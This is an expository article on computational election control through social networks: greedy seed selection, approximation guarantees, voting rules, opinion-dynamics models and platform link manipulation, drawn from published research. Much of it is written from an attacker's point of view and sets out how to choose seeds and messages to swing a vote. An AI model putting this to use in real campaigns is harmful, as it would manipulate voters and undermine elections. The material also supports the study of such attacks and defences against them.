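# Choosing seed users to sway multi-candidate elections through social networks: methods, misuse and defences

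## Background: elections, social networks and seed users

Election control through social networks means changing who wins a vote by recruiting a few people to influence their contacts, who then influence their own contacts. Researchers call the people or accounts at the start *seed users*, or *seeds*, and the party that recruits or places them the *attacker*. The *target candidate* is the one the attacker wants to win or, in some attacks, to lose. In *Voting-based Opinion Maximization*, Saha, Ke and colleagues (2022) studied the 2022 general election of the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists, and calculated that a hundred well-chosen seeds might have reversed the result. They based the calculation on a model of how members influence one another, without involving the actual voters.

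The methods draw on two lines of research that developed separately. Computer scientists studying marketing asked which customers a firm should win over first to get the most from word of mouth. Others studying voting asked how hard it is to rig an election under different voting rules.

### From customers to seeds

In this literature, a social network is a set of people and the links between them. *Opinion Dynamics*, a survey by Shirzadi, Cruciani and Zehmakan (2025), gives each link a direction and a positive weight, so Ana may influence Ben more than Ben influences Ana. Researchers don't observe these weights directly but infer them from traces such as joint papers or film ratings, and much depends on the inference.

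In *Mining the Network Value of Customers* (2001), Domingos and Richardson argued that a firm deciding whom to send an offer should consider both what each customer is likely to buy and her *network value*, the expected profit from the people she influences, the people they influence, and so on. They built a network from 2.8 million ratings on EachMovie, a film-recommendation site, and counted one user as influencing another if her ratings contributed to the other's recommendations. They computed the network value of 9,585 active users for the film *Space Jam*, and a few had far higher values than the rest. A network value of 20 meant that an offer to one customer brought in as much as offers to 20 more customers at no extra cost.

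In Domingos and Richardson's simulated campaigns, sending the offer to everyone always lost money. Choosing customers without considering their contacts also lost money when the offer was a discounted ticket, while taking the network into account produced profits that the other methods did not. The inputs were shaky, though. Domingos and Richardson had to assume how strongly an offer raises the chance of a sale, and their model's predictions had a correlation of only 0.18 with which films users went on to rate. They thought this remarkably high for a model that used nothing about a film except its genre. In a follow-up, *Mining Knowledge-Sharing Sites for Viral Marketing*, they sharply reduced the computation required.

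David Kempe, Jon Kleinberg and Éva Tardos took up the question in 2003. Kleinberg recalled in KDnuggets (2007), a data-mining newsletter, that the 2001 paper had helped to prompt theirs. They turned the question into a mathematical problem, now called *influence maximisation*, in which the task is to choose k people, the seeds, so that a message starting with them reaches the largest expected number of people. The expanded version of their paper, *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network* (Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos, 2015), sets out two models of how the message travels.

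In the *independent cascade model*, a person who receives the message gets a single chance to pass it to each contact. Each attempt succeeds with a given probability, whatever has happened before, and nobody retries after a failure. If contacts with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₘ have all tried to reach the same person, the chance that at least one succeeded is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₘ).

Two friends who each succeed half the time therefore reach her with probability 75%.

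In the *linear threshold model* social pressure adds up instead. Each person gives her contacts weights b₁, b₂, …, bₘ that sum to at most 1, and she has a threshold θ. She takes up the message as soon as the contacts who already have it carry enough weight:

(sum of b over contacts who have the message) ≥ θ.

Since nobody knows people's thresholds, Kempe and colleagues draw each one at random between 0 and 1. A person is then certain to join in once two friends with a weight of one half each have done so, because their weights add up to 1.

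In both models, a person is either reached or not reached, and anyone who has been reached stays that way. Saha and colleagues object that this suits a purchase better than an election, in which people change their minds up to polling day. Other models place opinions on a scale. *Speaking of Opinions* (Estrada, Glendinning and Nugent, 2026) compares these with yes-or-no models.

### The greedy algorithm and its guarantee

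Suppose influence spreads among five people under the independent cascade model. Ana reaches Dev and Eli with probability 0.6 each. Ben always reaches Dev, Cara always reaches Eli, and there are no other links. The attacker can choose two seeds.

The *greedy algorithm* adds seeds one at a time, always choosing the one with the largest immediate gain. It picks Ana first because she reaches 1 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 2.2 people on average, counting herself, against 2 for Ben or Cara. Ben would then add 1.4 people on average, because he counts as 1 and there is a 0.4 chance that Ana failed to reach Dev. Cara would add the same. The greedy pair therefore reaches 3.6 people on average, which is 90% of the 4 reached by the best pair, Ben and Cara.

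Ben was worth 2 on his own and only 1.4 after Ana. A function with such diminishing returns is *submodular*: a seed x adds no more to a larger seed set T than to a smaller set S inside it. In symbols,

f(S ∪ {x}) − f(S) ≥ f(T ∪ {x}) − f(T) whenever S ⊆ T,

where f is the expected number of people reached. Kempe and colleagues proved that f is submodular in both models. For the independent cascade the trick is to toss all the coins before the message sets out. Every link then either works or fails, and the seeds reach whomever they can get to along working links. A new seed contributes the people she can get to and the earlier seeds cannot, and the more earlier seeds there are, the fewer such people remain. This holds for every outcome of the coin tosses, so it holds for the average.

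Diminishing returns also explain why such a short-sighted method does well. At any stage, adding all k members of the best possible seed set to the greedy set would close the gap in expected reach between the two. Because returns diminish, at least one of those members must close at least 1/k of the gap alone, and the greedy choice gains at least as much. Each step therefore leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/k of the gap. After k steps, at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of it remains, which is always less than 1/e, or about 37%, so the greedy algorithm achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible reach. Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher had proved the general theorem decades earlier. In practice the guarantee is slightly weaker, because computing the expected reach exactly is intractable and it has to be estimated by simulation. Kempe and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations for each seed set.

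The greedy method was tested on a network of 10,748 physicists, with links between co-authors, to choose up to 30 seeds. In the linear threshold model, its seeds reached about 18% more people than the physicists with the most co-author links did, and over 40% more than those with the shortest average distance to everyone else. The best-connected people often belong to the same cluster, so the people they reach partly overlap. For the same reason, the hundred most popular accounts are probably a poor choice of seeds. But the test only compared ways of choosing seeds inside a model, with weights based on counts of joint papers, and did not measure whether anyone would have changed their mind.

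### What NP-hard means

There are more than 10⁸⁸ ways to choose 30 seeds from 10,748 people, and no known method quickly finds the best set in every network. This problem, called influence maximisation, is *NP-hard*. This means that if some method solved every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the network's size, a similarly fast method would exist for every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. Most computer scientists doubt that this is possible, but no one has proved it impossible. For the independent cascade model, even guaranteeing more than 63% of the best result is NP-hard.

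NP-hardness alone does not imply that the running time must grow exponentially. That takes a stronger conjecture, the exponential-time hypothesis, which states that one standard NP-hard problem needs exponential time. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reported that OpenAI announced a proof in October 2026 that the hypothesis is false. A more important limitation for elections is that NP-hardness concerns the worst case. The network an attacker faces may be an easy one, and an attacker seldom needs the very best seeds. In *Controlling Elections through Social Influence*, Wilder and Vorobeychik (2017) proved several hardness results for attacks on elections, but their experiments showed that quick approximate methods often came close to the best attack.

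Kempe and colleagues showed that if every person's threshold is fixed, say at one half, finding even a rough approximation with a useful guarantee is NP-hard. This matters because elections add another fixed threshold, the number of votes needed to win, and a candidate who falls one vote short gets nothing for the votes gained.

### Four ways to count the same votes

How many voters an attacker must reach, and which ones, depends on the voting rule. Suppose that 19 voters rank three candidates as follows.

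| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 3 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 2 | B, A, C |
| 4 | B, C, A |
| 6 | C, B, A |

*Plurality* gives each candidate one point for every voter who ranks them first. *Approval* voting lets each voter approve any number of candidates, and the candidate with the most approvals wins; in p-approval, every voter approves their top p. *Positional scoring* gives points by rank, for example 2 for first place, 1 for second and 0 for third (the Borda count for three candidates). A candidate's *Copeland score* is the number of rivals they beat in one-to-one majority contests.

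| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 7 | 6 | 6 | A |
| Approval (top two) | 9 | 15 | 14 | B |
| Positional (2, 1, 0) | 16 | 21 | 20 | B |
| Copeland | 0 | 1 | 2 | C |

Each candidate wins under at least one rule. C beats both A and B by 10 votes to 9, which makes C the *Condorcet winner*, the candidate who defeats every other head to head. Some elections have no Condorcet winner. A wins under plurality despite losing both head-to-head contests. Jean-Charles de Borda pointed out this defect in the eighteenth century, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* calls it the most pervasive problem with plurality. Approval results also depend on how many candidates each voter approves. If the eight voters who rank C second approve their top two candidates and everyone else approves only their first choice, C wins with 14 approvals.

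Now suppose an attacker wants B to win and can change one voter's mind. Under the Copeland rule, the attacker can persuade someone who ranks the candidates A, C, B to swap the last two. B then beats C by 10 to 9 and has the top score. The same swap has no effect under plurality, because that voter still votes for A. The attacker must instead persuade a supporter of A to put B first. A seed whose friends are all firm supporters of A could therefore help the attacker under Copeland but not under plurality.

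### Election control

Computational social choice, the branch of computer science that studies voting, includes work on a form of election rigging called *electoral control*. *Approximating Electoral Control Problems* (Bui, Chavrimootoo and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the person who runs an election changing its structure to get a preferred outcome, by adding, deleting or partitioning candidates or voters. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick began this work in 1992 with *constructive control*, where the goal is to make a chosen candidate the sole winner. Later researchers added *destructive control*, where the goal is only to stop a chosen candidate from being the sole winner.

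In the 19-voter example, the organiser can change the winner of the plurality election by striking B off the ballot. Two of B's supporters move to A and four to C, so C wins by 10 to 9. Voting rules differ in how vulnerable they are to such changes. *Candidate nomination for Condorcet-consistent voting rules* (2025) recounts an early result that adding candidates cannot make someone the Condorcet winner, because extra rivals cannot undo a defeat that the candidate has already suffered. Deleting candidates can, and in this example removing C makes B the Condorcet winner.

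Researchers long treated NP-hardness as protection against election control, and they still call a voting rule "resistant" to a type of control when working out the attack is NP-hard. Bui and colleagues question this inference because an attack slightly larger than necessary may work just as well as the smallest one. They show that, under approval voting, a fast algorithm can find a set of voters to add that exceeds the smallest sufficient set by at most a logarithmic factor. They also show that no fast algorithm offers any such guarantee for adding candidates under plurality, unless NP-hard problems have fast solutions.

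Wilder and Vorobeychik combined the two bodies of work. Their attacker is an outsider who picks seed users to spread a message that shifts how voters rank the target candidate, without changing the ballot or the electoral roll. With two candidates, constructive and destructive control are equivalent, because one candidate's loss is the other's win. With three, they differ. If a message leads one of the voters who rank the candidates A, B, C to put B first, A loses the plurality election to B by 6 votes to 7. This achieves the goal of an attacker who wanted A to lose but does not help one who wanted C to win.

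## Messages that cascade and change how voters rank candidates

In Wilder and Vorobeychik's model, every voter ranks all the candidates and votes for the one at the top. The attacker chooses k seeds and gives them a message praising the target candidate. The message spreads by the independent cascade model, and each voter it reaches, including the seeds, swaps the target with the candidate ranked directly above. In destructive control, the message criticises the target, and each voter it reaches moves the target down one place. The candidate with the most first places wins, and a tie counts as a failure for the attacker.

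Many voters who receive the message still vote as before. In constructive control, someone who ranks the target third moves the target up to second but still votes for the same favourite. Someone who already ranks the target first has nothing to change, though they may pass the message on. The attacker therefore gains votes only from people who rank the target second. In destructive control, only the target's own supporters change their votes, and each one the message reaches switches to their second choice. Hearing the message from five friends has the same effect as hearing it from one.

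The attacker in this model knows every voter's ranking and the probability on every link, an assumption that later researchers have relaxed.

### Margin of victory and probability of victory

Wilder and Vorobeychik's attacker tries to maximise either the target's expected margin of victory or the probability that the target wins. The best seeds can differ between these goals. Suppose the target needs ten more voters to win a two-candidate race. One seed set is certain to win over nine voters. Another wins over twelve voters half the time and nobody otherwise, which makes six on average. The first set gives a better expected margin, but the target always loses with it, while the second gives the target a 50% chance of winning.

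With two candidates, each voter who switches to the target adds one vote to the target and takes one from the opponent, so the margin changes by twice the number of switchers. Wilder and Vorobeychik measure the change in the margin rather than the margin itself because the target may still be behind at the end, and a guarantee of 63% of a negative margin would make no sense.

With more candidates, the attacker has to keep track of who loses the votes. For one particular outcome of the cascade, let

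- r be the number of reached voters who ranked the target second,
- r_j be the number of those who ranked rival j first,
- v_j be rival j's votes at the start, and
- L be the votes of the strongest rival at the start.

The target gains r votes and rival j loses r_j, so the target gains r + r_j on that rival. The change in the margin is then

min over all rivals j of [ r + r_j + (L − v_j) ].

The term L − v_j is the target's head start over a rival who began behind the strongest rival. The expected margin is the average of this minimum over all possible outcomes of the cascade.

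In an example election, A has 40 votes, B has 35 and the target C has 25, so C trails A by 15. The message reaches ten voters who rank A first and C second, so r = 10, r_A = 10, r_B = 0 and L = 40.

| Rival | r + r_j | L − v_j | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| B | 10 | 5 | 15 |

A now has 30 votes, and B and C have 35 each. C has gained 20 votes on A, but its margin against the strongest rival has improved by only 15, because that rival is now B instead of A. The minimum is therefore 15. C is tied with B, which still counts as a failure. In destructive control, the attacker needs only one rival to overtake the target, so the formula takes a maximum over rivals instead of a minimum.

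### Where the greedy algorithm keeps its guarantee

With two candidates, the expected margin is submodular by the same coin-toss argument as the expected reach, except that only voters who rank the target second count. The greedy algorithm therefore achieves at least 63% of the largest possible improvement. No fast algorithm can guarantee more unless P = NP, that is, unless every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. If all voters rank the target second, the task is the same as influence maximisation.

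A third candidate breaks this property. In the example above, suppose the attacker also wins over one voter who ranks B first and C second. At the start, this cuts C's deficit to A from 15 to 14, a gain of 1. After the ten supporters of A have switched, it turns a 35–35 tie between B and C into a 36–34 lead for C, a gain of 2. The same voter adds more to a larger campaign, which is the opposite of diminishing returns.

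The problem is hard because of the part of the formula that depends on which rivals lose votes. If all rivals start with equal votes, the attacker has to take votes from every one of them, and a plan that misses even one rival scores zero on this part. Wilder and Vorobeychik prove that finding even a very poor approximation of it is NP-hard.

They avoid this problem by ignoring the rivals and choosing seeds that win the target as many votes as possible. Each new vote improves the target's position by at least 1 against every rival and by at most 2 against the rival who led at the start, so a plan that wins r votes improves the margin by at least r and at most 2r. Since the greedy algorithm wins at least 63% as many votes as any other plan, it achieves at least half of 63%, or about 32%, of the best possible improvement in the margin. Wilder and Vorobeychik state this factor for destructive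 control but give a third of 63%, or about 21%, for constructive control, although the calculation here gives 32% for both. These factors do not get worse as the number of candidates grows.

### Why the probability of winning is harder

Suppose 100 voters have no links between them, and 41 support the target while 59 support the only opponent. The target needs 51 votes, so the attacker must win over ten people, each of whom has to be a seed because there are no links. The probability of victory stays at zero for the first nine seeds and rises to one with the tenth. Since none of the first nine produces a gain, a greedy algorithm has no basis for choosing one seed over another.

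The same cliff rules out any approximation guarantee. If every link either always works or never does, the probability of victory is 0 or 1 for any seed set. An algorithm that guaranteed even a thousandth of the best possible probability would have to find a winning set whenever one existed, because a losing set has probability 0. Running it with every possible number of votes needed would then give the largest number of voters that k seeds can reach. This would solve influence maximisation exactly, which is NP-hard. The result holds even with only two candidates.

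Wilder and Vorobeychik offer a weaker guarantee for elections that the attacker could win easily. Their algorithm replaces the all-or-nothing goal of winning with a score that counts each voter won over, up to a cap. This restores diminishing returns, and the algorithm then picks seeds greedily. It repeats this for every cap from the number of votes needed up to the whole electorate, and keeps the seed set that wins most often.

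For two candidates, let q be the best possible probability of winning over 1/α times as many voters as the target needs, where α is between 0 and 1. The algorithm's seeds win with probability at least

(0.63q − α) / (1 − α).

If some seed set is certain to persuade ten times as many voters as necessary, the algorithm wins at least 59% of the time. If the most any seed set is certain to persuade is twice the number needed, the guaranteed minimum is 26%, and below about 1.6 times the formula gives no guarantee. With more candidates, the 0.63 in the formula falls to 0.24, so there is a guarantee only when some seed set is certain to shift the margin by more than four times the necessary amount.

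### Tests against exact solutions

To see how much the greedy algorithm loses in practice, Wilder and Vorobeychik compared it with seed sets from a mixed-integer program, a method that finds the true optimum but takes too long on large networks. Even this optimum was for a random sample of cascade outcomes, since a network with m links has 2ᵐ of them. They used four networks:

- *netscience*, 1,461 researchers linked by collaboration
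- *facebook*, 2,888 users around ten central accounts
- *polblogs*, 1,224 political blogs linked to one another
- *irvine*, 1,889 students who exchanged messages at the University of California, Irvine.

Every link passed the message on with probability 0.1. For each network, the experiments used 30 random sets of voter rankings, with 2, 5 or 10 candidates, and gave the attacker 25, 50 or 100 seeds. With 50 seeds, the greedy algorithm achieved the following percentages of the optimal change in margin.

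| Network | Constructive: 2 candidates | 5 | 10 | Destructive: 2 candidates | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| netscience | 99.3 | 90.1 | 89.1 | 99.6 | 73.2 | 87.2 |
| facebook | 100 | 90.9 | 83.7 | 100 | 79.7 | 85.0 |
| polblogs | 100 | 97.8 | 99.2 | 100 | 97.8 | 99.3 |
| irvine | 100 | 95.4 | 97.4 | 99.8 | 99.0 | 97.3 |

The 73.2% for destructive control on *netscience* was the lowest figure for any number of seeds, but still far above the guaranteed 32%. With two candidates, the algorithm never fell below 98.8%.

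With 50 seeds and five candidates, both methods nearly always won when the target started close behind and nearly always lost when the target started far behind. In some elections between these extremes, the approximate method won with probability 0.1%, while the exact method found seeds that won with probability 99%. On average, the approximate method achieved 40–60% of the optimal probability of victory, depending on the network.

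The random rankings probably make the margin results look better than they would be in a real electorate. If each candidate's supporters are spread evenly through the network, a campaign that maximises the target's votes will take them from all rivals roughly equally. If supporters are clustered, the campaign could take almost all of those votes from one rival and leave another untouched, as in the example with A and B.

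### Bigger shifts and other voting rules

Moving a candidate exactly one place, however strong the pressure from friends, is a crude assumption. Corò, Cruciani and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Social Influence to Control Elections Based on Scoring Rules*, replaced it with a model they call *linear threshold ranking*. The message spreads by the linear threshold model. When it stops, each reached voter with threshold t moves the target up by

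(α / t) × (sum of the weights of the contacts who have the message)

places, rounded down, and never beyond first place. Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that can depend on the target's current rank, so that climbing from second to first can be harder than climbing from fifth to fourth. With α = 1, a voter with a threshold of 0.2 whose reached contacts carry a total weight of 0.6 moves the target up three places. A voter with a threshold of 0.5 and the same contacts moves the target up only one.

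This makes additional voters worth reaching. Under plurality, Wilder and Vorobeychik's attacker gained nothing by reaching someone who ranked the target fourth, but that voter can now switch directly to voting for the target. A reached voter who ranks the target in place p moves the target to the top with probability α/(p − 1). With α = 1, the probability is 1 from second place, 1/2 from third and 1/3 from fourth.

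Corò and colleagues show that their process is equivalent to one in which the message spreads first and each reached voter then changes their ranking with a probability that does not depend on which seeds the attacker chose. Under plurality, maximising the target's votes therefore amounts to influence maximisation with some voters weighted more heavily than others. Returns still diminish as seeds are added, so the greedy algorithm still works.

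They extend the result to any positional scoring rule in which a higher place never earns fewer points than a lower one, including approval of a fixed number of candidates and the Borda count. The greedy algorithm achieves at least 63% of the target's best possible expected score. For the margin, the factors are again a third of that figure in constructive control and half of it in destructive control. These factors still hold because no rival can lose more points from a voter than the target gains from that voter.

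*Election Manipulation in Social Networks with Single-Peaked Agents* (2023) uses a similar argument for voters who place candidates on a common line, such as left to right, and like candidates less the further they are from a favourite point on it. The algorithm counts the voters who would switch to the target candidate if the message reached them, and this count gives a bound on the margin.

### Messages about several candidates

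So far, all seeds have sent the same message about the same candidate. Real campaigns also attack rivals, or support a minor candidate to split a rival's vote. *Election Manipulation on Social Networks with Messages on Multiple Candidates* (Castiglioni, Ferraioli and colleagues) gives an example of a small election that the attacker can win only with such messages. The five voters are all connected, so every message reaches everyone. The target is candidate C, whom voters 3, 4 and 5 rank last.

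| Voter | First two choices | Vote after praise for C | Vote after praise for C and criticism of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, E | C | C |
| 2 | A, C | C | C |
| 3 | A, D | A | A |
| 4 | B, D | B | D |
| 5 | B, E | B | E |

Praise for C ties C with B at two votes each, and no other message about a single candidate does better than a tie. Adding criticism of B splits B's two votes between D and E, so C wins with two votes against one each for A, D and E.

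This freedom makes the attacker more powerful but the attack much harder to plan. In *Election Manipulation on Social Networks* (Castiglioni, Ferraioli and colleagues, 2021), each voter assigns every candidate a value, and each news article raises or lowers a candidate's value by 1. A voter who values A at 5 and C at 2 switches to C after three articles in C's favour, because ties go to the candidate in the more recent news. The attacker's budget is the total number of articles that the seeds send out. Castiglioni and colleagues call a voter *hard to manipulate* if the whole budget could not make that voter prefer the target candidate, and *uncertain* if it could.

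The greedy algorithm still has a guarantee if uncertain voters make up at least a fixed share of those who don't yet support the target, and hard voters number at most a fixed multiple of the budget. If the most reluctant uncertain voter needs δ articles to be convinced, the attacker sends δ articles to each seed, so that every uncertain voter who receives one seed's bundle switches to the target. The task is then influence maximisation again, with fewer seeds, and the guaranteed fraction is proportional to 1/δ.

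Without these conditions, no fast algorithm can guarantee any fraction of the best possible improvement unless P = NP. The proof uses elections in which the target cannot gain any votes and can win only if its rivals take votes from each other in exactly the right amounts. To see the difficulty, suppose the target C has 7 firm supporters, A has 7 and B has 5. A's supporters form separate groups of 4 and 3, and B's form groups of 3 and 2. The attacker can send two articles, and an article sent to anyone in a group reaches the whole group.

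Moving A's group of 3 to B and B's group of 2 to A leaves A and B with 6 votes each, and C wins. Either move alone makes things worse for C, because the first gives B 8 votes and the second gives A 9. An algorithm that takes only steps with an immediate benefit therefore makes neither move. Castiglioni and colleagues show that choosing the best-connected voters also fails here, as does choosing voters by PageRank, the measure of importance that Google introduced for web pages. With at least four candidates, finding the best attack is NP-hard even when the network is a single line, although a fast algorithm can solve ordinary influence maximisation exactly on such a network.

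An electorate with many committed voters may still be vulnerable. The theorem shows that the attacker cannot be sure of coming near the best attack, which in some elections includes an intricate exchange of votes between rivals. An attacker who wins over enough uncertain voters doesn't need such an exchange. Castiglioni and colleagues point out that the budget helps to determine which electorates are hard to manipulate, and suggest that a cap on campaign spending could make the attacker's problem intractable.

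The results also depend on how voters combine conflicting messages. In the earlier version of the work, which used rankings without values, the greedy algorithm has a guarantee only if some bundle of messages can lift a candidate from last place to first. With three candidates and a large budget, the guarantee is about 16% of the best possible improvement if criticism of both rivals is enough to do this. If the voter also needs praise for the target, the guarantee falls to about 11% with three candidates and disappears with four. Nobody knows which rule is closest to how people behave.

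Even with only two candidates, choosing seeds can be hard if some voters need two articles to change their minds and each seed can send only one. A seed may then have no effect until a second seed reaches the same voters, so the second seed can add more than the first. Castiglioni and colleagues prove that approximating this version is at least as hard as approximating the densest-subgraph problem, which asks for the k people in a network with the most links among themselves. They then rely on a theorem that no fast algorithm can approximate that problem within a constant factor if the exponential-time hypothesis is true.

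The hypothesis has since turned out to be false, so this barrier is no longer supported, although the link between the two problems still holds. The refutation does not help an attacker in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm is no better than exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer's memory. The other intractability results described here assume only that P and NP differ, so the refutation does not affect them.

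### Adding and removing links

An attacker who runs the platform, or has its cooperation, can also change the links between users. Hiding one user's posts from another removes a link, and showing users posts from strangers adds one. Castiglioni and colleagues study this with the seeds and their messages already fixed, so the attacker chooses only which links to change, sometimes with a limit on how many. The table shows what a fast algorithm can guarantee if P and NP differ.

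| Attacker's power | Two candidates, one message | Three candidates, one message | Two candidates, different messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a limited number of links | No constant factor | No constant factor | Nothing |
| Remove any number of links | Optimal solution | No constant factor | Nothing |
| Add a limited number of links | No constant factor | Nothing | Nothing |
| Add any number of links | Optimal solution | Nothing | Nothing |

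With two candidates and a single message, the message either helps the target or hurts them, which makes two cases easy to solve. An attacker who can add unlimited links adds every possible link if the message helps, and one who can remove unlimited links removes every link if it hurts.

With a third candidate, the same message can both help and hurt the target candidate, C. Suppose praise for B is spreading and turns supporters of both A and C towards B. The attacker wants it to reach A's supporters but not C's. If the only routes to A's supporters run through C's, the attacker has to choose which of C's supporters to lose, and being able to cut every link doesn't make that choice any easier.

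Choosing a limited number of links to add is harder than choosing seeds, even when the aim is only to reach as many people as possible. Unlike a seed, a link may be useless unless the attacker also adds others further along the chain, so no efficient algorithm can guarantee a constant fraction of the best possible reach.

Castiglioni and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the attacker's problem, with seeds or with links, is just as hard to approximate even for someone who already knows the best attack on a network that differs only in the probability of a single link. A platform's experience from one election may therefore not help it in the next, even though the network changes little between them.

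### Parliaments with several winners

*Multi-Winner Election Control via Social Influence* (Abouei Mehrizi and D'Angelo, 2020) models an attacker who supports a party rather than a single candidate. Each party has as many candidates as there are seats, and the candidates with the highest scores are elected. When a message about the target party reaches a voter, each of the party's candidates moves up one place in that voter's ranking, unless no opponent is ranked above that candidate. The attacker wants the party to gain as many seats as possible, either in total or relative to the strongest other party.

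Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee any fraction of the best result in constructive or destructive control, even with three parties, two seats and links that always pass the message on. This is because a party gains either a whole seat or nothing. For example, suppose a plurality election has 100 voters, two seats and two parties, X and Y. Half the voters rank X's first candidate top and Y's first candidate second. The other half rank X's second candidate top and Y's second candidate second. Y, the target party, starts with no seats, and ties go to Y.

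If the message reaches 24 voters in each half, Y's candidates get 24 votes each and X's get 26, so Y gains 48 voters but no seats. If it reaches only 25 voters, all in the same half, Y's candidate there ties with X's and takes a seat. An algorithm that maximises votes can therefore win no seats where a smaller campaign would have won one. As with the probability of victory, guaranteeing any fraction of the best result would require the algorithm to find a seat whenever one could be won, which is NP-hard.

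Abouei Mehrizi and D'Angelo recover the usual approximation factors by having the attacker maximise the total points of a party's candidates. This is a variation on *straight-party voting*, in which people vote for a party's whole list. The greedy algorithm then guarantees a gain in the party's points arbitrarily close to 63% of the largest possible. For the party's margin over the strongest other party, the factors are just under a third of 63% in constructive control and half of 63% in destructive control. These guarantees don't extend to seats. In the example, Y's total rises from 0 to 48 points without gaining it a seat.

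## Opinions that shift gradually, and why the highest average may not win

Cascade models cannot represent a voter who likes two candidates almost equally and wavers for weeks as friends praise each of them. In *Opinion maximization in social networks*, Gionis, Terzi and Tsaparas (2013) argued that opinions form as people constantly adjust to one another, and used models in which people repeatedly average one another's views. A voter's opinion of a candidate is a number from 0 (wholly negative) to 1 (wholly positive). With several candidates, each voter has a number for each and votes for the candidate with the highest.

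### Two averaging rules

The older rule is the *DeGroot model*, which dates from 1974. Let x_i(t) be voter i's opinion of one candidate after t rounds of influence, and let w_ij be the weight that voter i gives to voter j's opinion. No weight is negative, and each voter's weights sum to 1. In every round, all voters update at once:

x_i(t + 1) = sum over all j of w_ij x_j(t).

Suppose Ana's opinion of a candidate is 0 and Ben's is 1, and each gives equal weight to both opinions. After one round, both opinions are 0.5 and stay there. More generally, if everyone influences everyone else, directly or through others, and at least one person gives some weight to their own current opinion, all opinions converge on the same number. Gionis and colleagues point out that real groups rarely reach consensus.

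The *Friedkin-Johnsen model* allows for lasting disagreement. Each voter i has an original opinion s_i, which never changes, and a *stubbornness* d_i between 0 and 1, which is the weight they give to it:

x_i(t + 1) = d_i s_i + (1 − d_i) × [sum over all j of w_ij x_j(t)].

A voter with stubbornness d_i = 1 always keeps their original opinion, and one with d_i = 0 follows the DeGroot rule. Some papers instead use *susceptibility*, which is 1 − d_i. Shirzadi and colleagues call the original opinion private and the changing one expressed, so a voter can keep expressing a milder opinion than the one they hold.

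If Ana and Ben listen only to each other and both have stubbornness 0.5, they are again both at 0.5 after one round. Because each still gives weight to their original opinion, they move to 0.25 and 0.75 after the second round and 0.375 and 0.625 after the third. They settle at 1/3 and 2/3. Opinions that no longer change are in *equilibrium*, and if everyone is at least slightly stubborn, there is exactly one equilibrium. The rule involves no chance, so a computer can find the equilibrium by repeating the update. Gionis and colleagues needed about 50 to 100 rounds on their networks.

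An election may take place before opinions reach equilibrium, so Saha and colleagues fix a *time horizon*, the number of rounds before the vote. By round t, a seed can have affected only people at most t links away, so a well-placed seed may be useless if the vote comes too soon. When they chose 100 seeds for a vote after 5, 10 or 20 rounds, only 42%, 48% and 61% of them, respectively, were also among the seeds chosen for a vote after 30. The overlap doesn't show how much an attacker would lose by planning for the wrong horizon, since different seed sets can do almost equally well, and total opinion barely changed after round 20. The model also doesn't specify how long a round lasts, which is a harder problem for an attacker.

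Saha and colleagues also assume that opinions of different candidates spread independently. Praise for candidate A raises opinions of A without lowering anyone's opinion of B, and the candidates compete only when voters compare their final opinions. In real campaigns, however, praise for one candidate often implies criticism of another.

### What a seed does

In these models, a seed is a person whose opinion of the target candidate the attacker sets to 1 and who never changes it. Under the Friedkin-Johnsen rule, this means setting the seed's original opinion and stubbornness to 1. Such a seed influences others in every round, whereas a seed in the independent cascade model gets one chance to influence each contact. If nobody else is stubborn and the seed's influence can reach everyone, a single seed eventually brings the whole network to 1. Other people's stubbornness or a short time horizon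 can each prevent this.

Gionis and colleagues posed the problem now called *opinion maximisation*: choose k people so that fixing their expressed opinions at 1 makes the sum of everyone's expressed opinions as large as possible in equilibrium. *Wiser than the Wisest of Crowds* (2024) describes their paper as the start of research on optimisation in the Friedkin-Johnsen model. In their version, people dislike both departing from their private opinion and disagreeing with friends. They keep this discomfort as low as possible by expressing the average

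x_i = (s_i + sum over friends j of w_ij x_j) / (1 + sum over friends j of w_ij),

where w_ij is now the strength of a link and need not sum to 1. This is the Friedkin-Johnsen rule with stubbornness 1 / (1 + total link strength). Someone with three links of strength 1 has stubbornness 1/4, and someone with 99 has stubbornness 1/100, so popular people are easily swayed.

Finding the best k people is NP-hard, even in a network where everyone has d friends, all links have strength 1 and all private opinions are 0. Someone who is not a seed can reach an opinion of at most d/(d + 1), and only if all their friends are seeds. The total is therefore as high as possible only when every link has a seed on at least one end. Deciding whether k people can cover all the links in this way is known to be NP-hard.

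The greedy algorithm still achieves at least 63% of the best possible total, because extra seeds bring diminishing returns. Gionis and colleagues prove this using a random walk that starts at one voter. At each person, the walk ends with a probability equal to that person's stubbornness, and otherwise moves to a friend, favouring stronger links. The starting voter's equilibrium opinion is the average private opinion of the people at whom such walks end. A walk that reaches a seed ends there and counts as an opinion of 1. A new seed raises the total by ending walks that would otherwise have ended elsewhere, and fewer walks reach it when there are already more seeds.

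This argument relies on walks of unlimited length, so it doesn't apply to a vote on a fixed day. Saha and colleagues separately prove that returns diminish at every time horizon. The total remains NP-hard to maximise even when the vote comes after a single round.

### Changing private opinions instead

Wang, Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *Opinion Maximization in Social Networks by Modifying Internal Opinions*, study a campaign that changes k people's private opinions to 1. Unlike seeds, these people still listen to their friends, so the opinions they express may stay below 1. This difference makes the problem easy enough to solve exactly.

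In equilibrium, every expressed opinion satisfies

x_i = d_i s_i + (1 − d_i) × [sum over all j of w_ij x_j].

These equations are linear, and their solution is a weighted average of private opinions:

x_i = sum over all j of m_ij s_j.

Here m_ij is the share of voter i's final opinion that comes from voter j's private opinion. It depends on the links and on people's stubbornness, but not on what anyone thinks. Adding up all the voters gives

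total = sum over all j of ρ_j s_j, where ρ_j = sum over all i of m_ij.

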